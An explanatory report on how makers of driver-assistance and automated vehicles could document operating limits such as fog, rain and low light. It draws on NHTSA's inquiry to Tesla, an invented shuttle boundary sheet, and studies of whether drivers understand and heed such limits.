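NHTSA's July letter, part of its investigation into crashes in poor visibility, is more specific about conditions than any of these rules. Testers can use its questions, with some additions, as a checklist for their own documents.

| NHTSA's question | What an operator also needs |
|---|---|
| At what maximum distance does the system detect objects in clear, well-lit conditions, fog, smoke and glare? | the distance at which it detects 95% of them, for pedestrians and vehicles separately |
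| At what maximum distance does it classify them? | the highest speed from which the car can stop within that distance |
| How accurately does it measure relative speed in each condition? | whether the error delays braking |
| Which poor conditions does it recognise and continue through? | the failure rate in those conditions |
| In which does it hand over to the driver? | how many seconds of notice the driver gets |
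| Which can it not recognise? | how to recognise them without the car's help |

Detecting an object means registering that something is there, and classifying it means identifying what it is. A car might detect a shape at 80 metres but identify it as a pedestrian only at 40. If the car brakes only for shapes it has identified, it has only 40 metres to stop.

"Maximum" is a poor word here, because a system that detects only one pedestrian in ten at 60 metres still has a maximum detection distance of at least 60 metres. The list also omits darkness and rain, consistent with the letter's narrow definition of reduced visibility, but a document for drivers should include both.

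The agency asks Tesla for the severity at which each figure applies, such as the visibility range or fog density. If Tesla has no figures for a condition, it must supply comparable test data. If it has no such data either, it must explain how it expects performance to differ from that in clear conditions, and on what basis. This is a good way to handle missing data because readers could distinguish measurements from engineers' expectations.

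NHTSA also asks Tesla to list every way it tells customers about these limits, before and after purchase, and to assess how well customers' expectations match what the system can do.

### A boundary sheet

An operator needs the same information on one page. The sheet below is for an imaginary shuttle with a supervisor on board, and all its numbers are invented. The shuttle may fail to stop for an adult dummy in dark clothes in at most 5% of runs. It now runs software version 4.2. The bound is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, calculated as for repeated track tests.

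| Conditions | Runs | Failures | Bound | Status | What the shuttle does | What the operator must do | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight above 1,000 lux, dry, clear air, sun at least 15° high | 300 | 2 | 2.1% | Supported | drives at up to 40 km/h | supervise as usual | 4.2 |
| Street lighting, 10 to 100 lux, dry, clear air | 200 | 3 | 3.8% | Supported | drives at up to 40 km/h | supervise as usual | 4.2 |
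| Dim lighting, 1 to 10 lux, dry, clear air | 150 | 2 | 4.1% | Reduced | drives at up to 20 km/h | stop it if it goes faster | 4.2 |
| Daylight, rain of 2.5 to 10 mm/h | 100 | 12 | 19% | Unsupported | detects the rain and parks at the next stop | drive manually or wait | 4.2 |
| Daylight, fog with 100 to 200 m visibility | 20 | 0 | 14% | Unsupported | does not recognise the fog and carries on | stop the shuttle | 4.2 |
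| Daylight, dry, sun ahead and below 15° | 0 | none | none | Untested | unknown | do not start; stop if already moving | none |
| Daylight, light snow | 80 | 0 | 3.7% | Untested | unknown | do not start; stop if already moving | 4.1 |

"Supported" means the bound is at or below 5%. "Reduced" means the shuttle meets the requirement only with a restriction, as in dim light, where all 150 runs took place at 20 km/h. "Unsupported" means tests in that condition did not show that the shuttle meets the requirement. The reader can see why from the bound and the number of failures. In rain, the shuttle failed in 12 of 100 runs, far too often. In fog it never failed, but 20 runs are too few to bring the bound down to 5%.

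The supervisor has the most to do in fog, because the shuttle doesn't detect the problem and keeps driving. A sheet that lists only test results would leave this out. The supervisor can't measure visibility by eye, so the operating company should describe the visibility limit using landmarks, such as a church tower 200 metres from the depot.

Any condition without a row counts as untested. This sheet has no row for 100 to 1,000 lux, so dusk counts as untested even though the shuttle passes in both brighter and dimmer light. The shuttle probably works at dusk too, but detection does not always improve as light increases, so the maker should run the tests before adding a row.

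The sheet also has to state what the test dummy wore, because some cars that brake for a dummy in ordinary clothes fail to brake for one in reflective workwear. If road crews work along the route, the sheet needs either results from runs with reflective workwear or a warning that nobody has tested it.

### Why "untested" differs from "unsupported"

The sheet restricts the shuttle in both cases, but it should list them separately because the engineers need to do different things next. They need to repair what caused the 12 failures in rain, whereas they still need to run the first tests in low sun, which may show that nothing needs fixing.

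The difference also matters when an operator can't avoid a condition. If rain begins while the shuttle is on a level crossing, the supervisor has to decide whether to let it continue off the crossing. The sheet suggests that it would stop for most pedestrians but miss roughly one in eight, so the supervisor should be ready to brake. If the sun is low ahead instead, the supervisor has no figure and should assume that the shuttle may not detect anyone.

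Treating untested conditions as permitted would reward makers for not testing. A maker that tests its shuttle in rain and finds 12 failures has to restrict its use in rain, while a competitor that never tests in rain could keep driving in it. If the same restriction applies to untested conditions, testing can only widen the conditions in which a shuttle may drive.

The snow row shows how a software update changes the status. Version 4.1 passed all 80 runs and would count as "supported" if it were still in use. Nobody has tested 4.2 in snow, so the status is "untested", but the old runs stay on the page. "Unsupported" would wrongly suggest that 4.2 had been tried in snow, and deleting the row would hide useful evidence. The maker could restore the "supported" status more quickly by replaying recordings from the earlier runs and repeating only a few runs on the track.

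### Commercial secrecy

Makers have some reason to worry that a boundary sheet would help their competitors. DGITM, a directorate of the French transport ministry, observes that describing the hazards a system can handle reveals its detection capabilities, which are probably the most commercially sensitive data. But competitors can learn a good deal anyway by buying a car, hiring a track and driving the car at a dummy in the dark, as AAA did. Keeping such results secret mainly withholds them from buyers, who can't run these tests.

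A boundary sheet doesn't need training data, source code or alarm thresholds, which show how a maker achieved its results. Under the procedure in NHTSA's letter, a company can already mark individual items as confidential, with reasons, but must also submit a redacted version for the public.

In practice, companies can withhold much more. Popa describes Tesla's reports on two fatal crashes in October 2025, in which cars with driver assistance engaged had stopped in live motorway lanes. Tesla redacted the crash narrative, the software version and the field for the operating area. The Dutch regulator also sealed its safety review of FSD Supervised at Tesla's request. A competitor would probably learn little from a version number, but without the software version or the operating area, an outsider can't tell whether a crash happened within the declared limits, or whether a later update fixed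 the cause.

### Liability

A lawyer might advise against publishing a failure rate, because a victim's family could use it to show that the maker knew of the danger. A table row that marks a condition as "supported" might also look like a promise, whereas a vague warning about bad weather carries neither risk.

Vague warnings offer companies less legal protection than they seem to. In August 2025 a federal jury in Florida ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash that happened while Autopilot, its older assistance system, was engaged. The claims included failure to warn, although Tesla's manual told drivers to stay attentive. Courts and regulators can also obtain internal test results, so a failure rate left out of the manual can still come up at trial. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, allows courts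 to order a company to disclose evidence and to presume a defect if it refuses.

Stating the failure rate next to the status can keep the sheet from looking like a promise, since "Supported" with a bound of 3.8% plainly allows for some failures. Publishing the figures may still increase some makers' legal costs, especially if their competitors publish nothing. That is a good argument for a rule that binds every maker rather than a voluntary scheme.

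### Disclosure to adversaries

The case for secrecy is stronger in military use. An enemy who learns that a detector finds only 30% of tanks in snow can move tanks when it snows. Any army knows from physics that cameras work poorly in fog, but an enemy could not work out the same way that a model trained on desert images fails against a green background.

This justifies keeping the sheet from the public, but not from the people who use the system. An analyst who approves targets is already cleared to handle classified material, and needs to know the failure rate in snow more than anyone. A military could give operators the full table, give legislators the statuses without the exact limits, and publish only the test method. The drawback is that outsiders couldn't check whether the operators had received the table.

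### Sheets that go stale

A printed manual can be wrong within weeks if the maker updates the software over the air. According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Owners who had learned from older instructions to listen for the chime would no longer hear it.

Makers can fix this by delivering the sheet with the software and showing it on the car's screen, with any row they have not retested marked "untested". The sheet could carry the software identification number that UNECE already provides for, which covers the software relevant to a vehicle's approval. Article 13 of the AI Act will also require instructions to describe any changes the provider planned at the time of the first assessment, and the maintenance a system needs, including software updates.

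Frequent updates make it hard to keep the page of limits current, because a maker that releases new software every two weeks can't repeat hundreds of track runs each time. It could retest a few conditions near the system's limits, replay recordings for some others, and mark the rest "untested" until the next full round. If most of the page is then "untested", the maker is changing the software faster than it can test it, and the operator should know that before driving into fog. A separate problem is that operators may not read the page.

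## Whether operators understand and heed the limits

A precisely documented limit helps only if drivers know it and act on it. Most research on this concerns adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and lane centring, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Researchers have measured what drivers know about these systems far more often than how drivers behave in conditions such as fog.

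### What drivers know

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026), the motoring club's research charity, surveyed 3,466 American drivers online in August and September 2025. Each judged 28 statements about cruise control and lane centring true or false, including one that sun glare may affect lane centring. Among drivers who had bought their car in the past five years, both new-car and used-car buyers averaged about 65% on cruise control and 67% on lane centring.

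Someone who knew nothing would score about 50% by guessing. If drivers know a share *k* of the answers and guess the rest, then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.65

and *k* is only 30%. The same drivers rated their confidence at 62 to 65% of the maximum. The Foundation divides confidence by the score and gets a ratio close to 1, which looks like good self-knowledge. But a driver who guessed every answer with no confidence at all would still score 50%, so the comparison flatters people who know little.

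Some drivers don't know which systems their cars have. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 American owners of recent cars that, according to a catalogue, have adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Of these owners, 17.1% believed their car lacked adaptive cruise control and 29.4% believed it lacked lane keeping. A driver who has never switched on cruise control can't misuse it in fog, but emergency braking is normally on from the start, so a driver may rely on it without ever having thought about its limits.

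AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Mapping Comprehension of ADAS across Different Road Users* (2023) concludes that owning a driver assistance system may raise drivers' confidence in their knowledge without raising the knowledge itself, and recommends that teaching give priority to limitations. Drivers also trusted assistance technology more in 2025 than in 2019, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation*, a summary of the Foundation's surveys.

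### Manuals, sellers and practice

In the 2026 survey, about half of the buyers whose car had cruise control and a manual had read about the system in the manual, compared with a fifth of renters. Only 10 to 15% of new-car buyers and 6 to 9% of used-car buyers recalled a seller explaining the operating conditions or when the system might behave unexpectedly.

In the same survey, 88% of drivers said they were interested in learning about a new car's systems when buying it, and nearly half of those would spend more than 15 minutes on it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety then offered 3,582 people a link to a five-minute guide. Only 397 opened it, and 156 (4%) looked at any of the information. Telling people their own test score reduced the share who opened the guide to 6%, compared with 14% for a plain invitation. The link came at the end of a long survey, so more drivers might read a guide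 on the dashboard of a new car. So few people read this one that the researchers couldn't measure whether it taught them anything.

Most owners learn a system's limits by driving, which works poorly for rare conditions. A 2022 AAA study, described in AutoVision News' *Practice Doesn't Equal Perfect*, followed 39 new users of adaptive cruise control for six months. Their understanding improved, but some still believed at the end that the system worked in all weather. AAA (2022) reported that the new users rarely matched drivers who had received thorough training.

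When operators overlook a system's limits, the reason is probably a lack of feedback. Suppose a car's emergency braking misses half of all pedestrians in fog. Its owner may drive through fog ten times a year without ever needing it to stop for a pedestrian. Every trip ends safely, so the system seems to work in fog.

Showing drivers how a system fails may help them understand its limits. ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS* reports an AAA study in which drivers who met both routine situations and rare ones beyond the system's ability understood it better than drivers who met only routine ones. A dealer can't arrange fog for a test drive but could show a film of the car hitting a dummy in fog, though dealers may not want to.

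### Why some boundaries are easier to learn

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn when an AI errs, using a simple game. Objects that differ in features such as colour, shape and size pass along an assembly line. An AI called Marvin advises whether each is defective, and the player either accepts the advice or presses a button that works out the right answer. Accepting good advice earns 4 cents, accepting bad advice costs 16 cents, and pressing the button earns nothing. If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting pays only when

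4p > 16(1 − p)

or when *p* is above 80%. Players can't judge the objects themselves, so they can do well only by learning where Marvin fails. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 online workers for each version of the game and left out the lowest-scoring quarter.

One player's version of Marvin failed on every small circle and on nothing else. After some losses, she began to override it on small red circles. She then made mistakes on small blue circles and learned those separately. She didn't work out that colour was irrelevant until about halfway through the game, and she made few mistakes after that.

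Players earned more when one combination of features, such as red squares, described all the errors made by the AI, Marvin, than when it took two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more features to keep track of. How consistently the errors followed the pattern mattered most. When Marvin erred on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects in the pattern and never elsewhere, the share of players making the best choice rose over time. When it erred on 85% of the objects in the pattern and 15% of the others, that share stayed near one half.

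The payoffs may partly explain that last result. Outside the pattern, accepting advice that is right 85% of the time earns only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents from a Marvin that never errs there. Players therefore had less reason to tell the two groups apart. Still, accepting advice inside the pattern cost 13 cents on average, which should have been reason enough to avoid it.

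Detectors in cars make the kind of errors that players could not learn. They miss a few pedestrians in good light, many more in bad light, and some because of what the pedestrians are wearing. Drivers also have a much harder task than the players, who saw the result of every choice within seconds and had a button that was always right. Few drivers will work out when a detector fails unless somebody tells them.

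This is a reason to publish a simpler limit than the one the tests found. In the earlier example of a detector that needs more light as fog thickens, the true boundary is a curve, and drivers won't calculate how much light a given fog requires. "Don't rely on it in fog after dark" excludes some well-lit streets where the detector works, but people can remember it. Bansal and colleagues make a similar recommendation to developers, because a slightly less accurate model can help a person and the model perform better together if its errors are easier to predict.

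### When an update moves the errors

In a companion paper, also from 2019, Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can raise an AI's accuracy and still lower the performance of the person and the AI together. In an invented example, a driver-assistance system fails on every foggy trip, which is 10% of trips, and never otherwise. Its driver has learned to take over in fog, so no failure goes uncorrected. An update then fixes the fog problem but makes the system fail in low sun, on 5% of trips. Accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but the driver still takes over only in fog, so uncorrected failures rise from none to 5% of trips.

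Bansal and colleagues measure this with *backward compatibility*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one still gets right. Here it is 85 out of 90, or 94%. They recommend training new versions with a penalty for errors on cases where users have learned to trust the system. For a carmaker that updates its software every few weeks, an easier first step would be to tell owners in which conditions the new version performs worse, since release notes usually list only improvements.

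Later research has not settled how far these results extend. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment in which 577 people used an AI that drew diagrams and made errors on 10, 30 or 50% of either easy or hard tasks. People used it less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use more than errors on hard ones. This suggests people notice how often an AI fails more readily than where it fails. However, the experiment did not vary how easy the error pattern was to learn, so it is not a replication. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper from July 2026, still reports that research comparing patterns of AI errors is scarce.

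### Alerts

With an alert, the driver doesn't have to remember the limit. People take over faster when an alert makes a sound or vibrates, so it is puzzling that Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red with a chime to yellow with no chime.

NHTSA (2026) has asked Tesla to explain the change and to supply the metrics it used and any studies of how the change affects drivers' ability to recognise that they need to intervene. The agency has also asked for the font size, colour, loudness and duration of every such alert, and whether a driver can swipe it away. Tesla's reasons are not public, but there are reasonable arguments for the change. Yellow conventionally means caution and red means danger, and a chime that sounds in every patch of glare would soon annoy people. But a silent alert reaches only a driver who looks at the screen, so in fog it can miss both a careful driver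 watching the road and a careless one looking at a phone.

Frequent false alarms weaken the response to true ones. In 1995 Bliss and colleagues found that most people in a laboratory task responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. The following results assume that operators respond the same way to the alarm in the earlier example, which is based on estimated detection distance.

| Alarm threshold | Bad stretches that trigger an alarm | Alarms that are true | Bad stretches where the driver responds |
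|---|---|---|---|
| 133 m | 50% | 84% | 42% |
| 150 m | 80% | 55% | 44% |
| 166 m | 95% | 28% | 27% |

The most sensitive setting catches nearly every bad stretch and gets the fewest responses. Real drivers may do better because they can look through the windscreen and check. A carmaker could also reserve the chime for the worst conditions and use a silent yellow symbol for milder ones. Tesla may have intended this, but the severe cases would still need a chime.

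Drivers respond to reminders to pay attention, though perhaps not as makers hope. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for more than 12,000 miles in total and received 3,858 attention warnings. They typically responded within about three seconds, mostly by nudging the steering wheel. The software accepts a nudge whether or not the driver has looked up. Drivers may also need more reminders as they get used to a system. The AAA Foundation followed 30 drivers for several weeks, and their attention to the road tended to drop over that time, according to AAA Western and Central New York's *Trust but Verify*. The drivers also, sensibly, used the systems more when motorway driving was less demanding.

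Alerts that a system has switched off matter as much as alerts about operating conditions. After testing driver assistance systems in heavy traffic, AAA (2025) asked carmakers to make shutoff alerts more visible.

### "All conditions" and the duty to supervise

Tesla tells drivers that they must supervise FSD at all times, and the product's name now includes the word "Supervised." Its website advertises that the system "Drives for You" and adds in a footnote that it requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. The company says neither FSD nor Autopilot is a self-driving system and both need a driver in active control, according to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, a Vietnamese news report from September 2026.

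The public statements that NHTSA lists in its letter give the opposite impression. When someone said that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla advertised that FSD works anywhere it is available, "not just on one highway at noon in July in perfect conditions", apparently a dig at competitors that declare a narrow ODD. When a user asked about texting while using FSD, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver who makes espresso at the wheel and talks about taking a nap.

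Tesla could argue that nobody takes a joke about espresso as an instruction, and that the car monitors whether the driver is watching. But in 2025 NHTSA also objected to a message inside the car that recommended engaging the system when the driver might not be able to supervise it. Soha describes a message that reports drowsiness and tells the driver to stay focused with FSD, which a tired driver could easily read as advice to switch it on. In October 2026 a driver whose car had hit a parked police car in California reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, though Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed the system was active.

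Experiments suggest that such messages can change what people believe. In an AAA Foundation study that Automotive Fleet describes, 90 participants received a short introduction to the same kind of assistance system. Descriptions that stressed convenience and played down limitations led people to expect more of it. Names matter too. When IIHS asked drivers in 2019 about systems identified only by name, 48% thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with at most 33% for any other name. InsideEVs' *IIHS* explains that the researchers left out the manufacturers' names, so the brand is unlikely to account for much of the difference.

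Surveys of owners are harder to interpret. Carrier Management reports an IIHS survey of 600 regular users, in which 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% of those with Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Advertising may have contributed to these differences, but so may the design, since Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The owners also differed in age. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while Autopilot owners tended to be younger, according to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*.

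No public study shows how many drivers who use FSD believe it works in fog, so Tesla's answer to NHTSA's question about customers' expectations could be valuable.

### Pilots, nurses and image analysts

Professionals get more training than drivers, but training does not reliably make them question a machine. In 1998 Mosier and colleagues showed airline pilots in a simulator a false engine fire message while the other engine instruments read normal. The pilots shut the engine down, although they told the researchers that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

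Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a similar result from health care. In the study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses judged which patients needed urgent attention. Accurate AI predictions improved their judgements by 50 to 60%. Badly wrong predictions made their judgements much worse, even when the screen showed data that contradicted the AI. The researchers conclude that a brief training session is not enough, and that organisations should test people and software together under good, mediocre and poor AI performance.

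The evidence for image analysis is more encouraging. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested short statements of how an AI performs on particular kinds of case, much like one row of a boundary sheet. The 225 participants classified satellite images, birds or product reviews with an AI's help. The statements could raise joint accuracy by helping people catch more of the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was good. The study measured this effect on decisions, not just on knowledge. But the participants were not trained analysts, and they read the statement while they worked, with time to apply it.

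Analysts may also learn a system's limits on their own more easily than drivers do, because they can check many detections an hour against the image in front of them. Some soldiers who worked with Maven noticed that an algorithm got worse when the weather changed. Nobody has published a measurement of how accurately they judged the decline.

### From knowledge to behaviour

Better understanding does not always lead to safer use. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote job application letters with an AI that sometimes suggested ungrammatical phrases. Those given an explanation of how the system worked understood it better but left more errors in their letters. Understanding how a tool works may make people trust it more without helping them see where it fails. Mohammad and colleagues cite research in which drivers with a more accurate understanding of a system kept safer distances and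 reacted faster in some situations, but they add that this benefit does not hold at every level of automation.

The design of the controls may influence drivers more than written guidance does. Some systems stay on when the driver steers a little, while others switch off and have to be restarted. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, an IIHS survey of 1,260 owners, found that those whose cars allow shared steering were 40 to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The survey did not observe how they drove.

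The evidence of changed behaviour is strongest for messages that arrive at the moment of decision. Audible and vibrating alerts make drivers take over faster, attention reminders get them to put their hands back on the wheel, and people make better decisions when they have a statement of where an AI fails in front of them. Thorough training probably changes behaviour too, though its effects in fog or darkness are unknown. The evidence on exposure to rare failures and on the wording of advertisements is mostly about what people know or expect, not what they do. There is little evidence on how owner's manuals affect behaviour, knowledge or expectations, except that half of owners don't read them.

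None of these studies gave drivers a specific limit, such as 100 metres of visibility, and then measured whether they slowed down when they reached it. A carmaker could test this cheaply by showing the limit on the screen in half of its cars whenever fog is likely, then comparing the two groups' speeds in fog. If drivers' average speeds have a standard deviation of 15 km/h, about 140 drivers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5 km/h difference.
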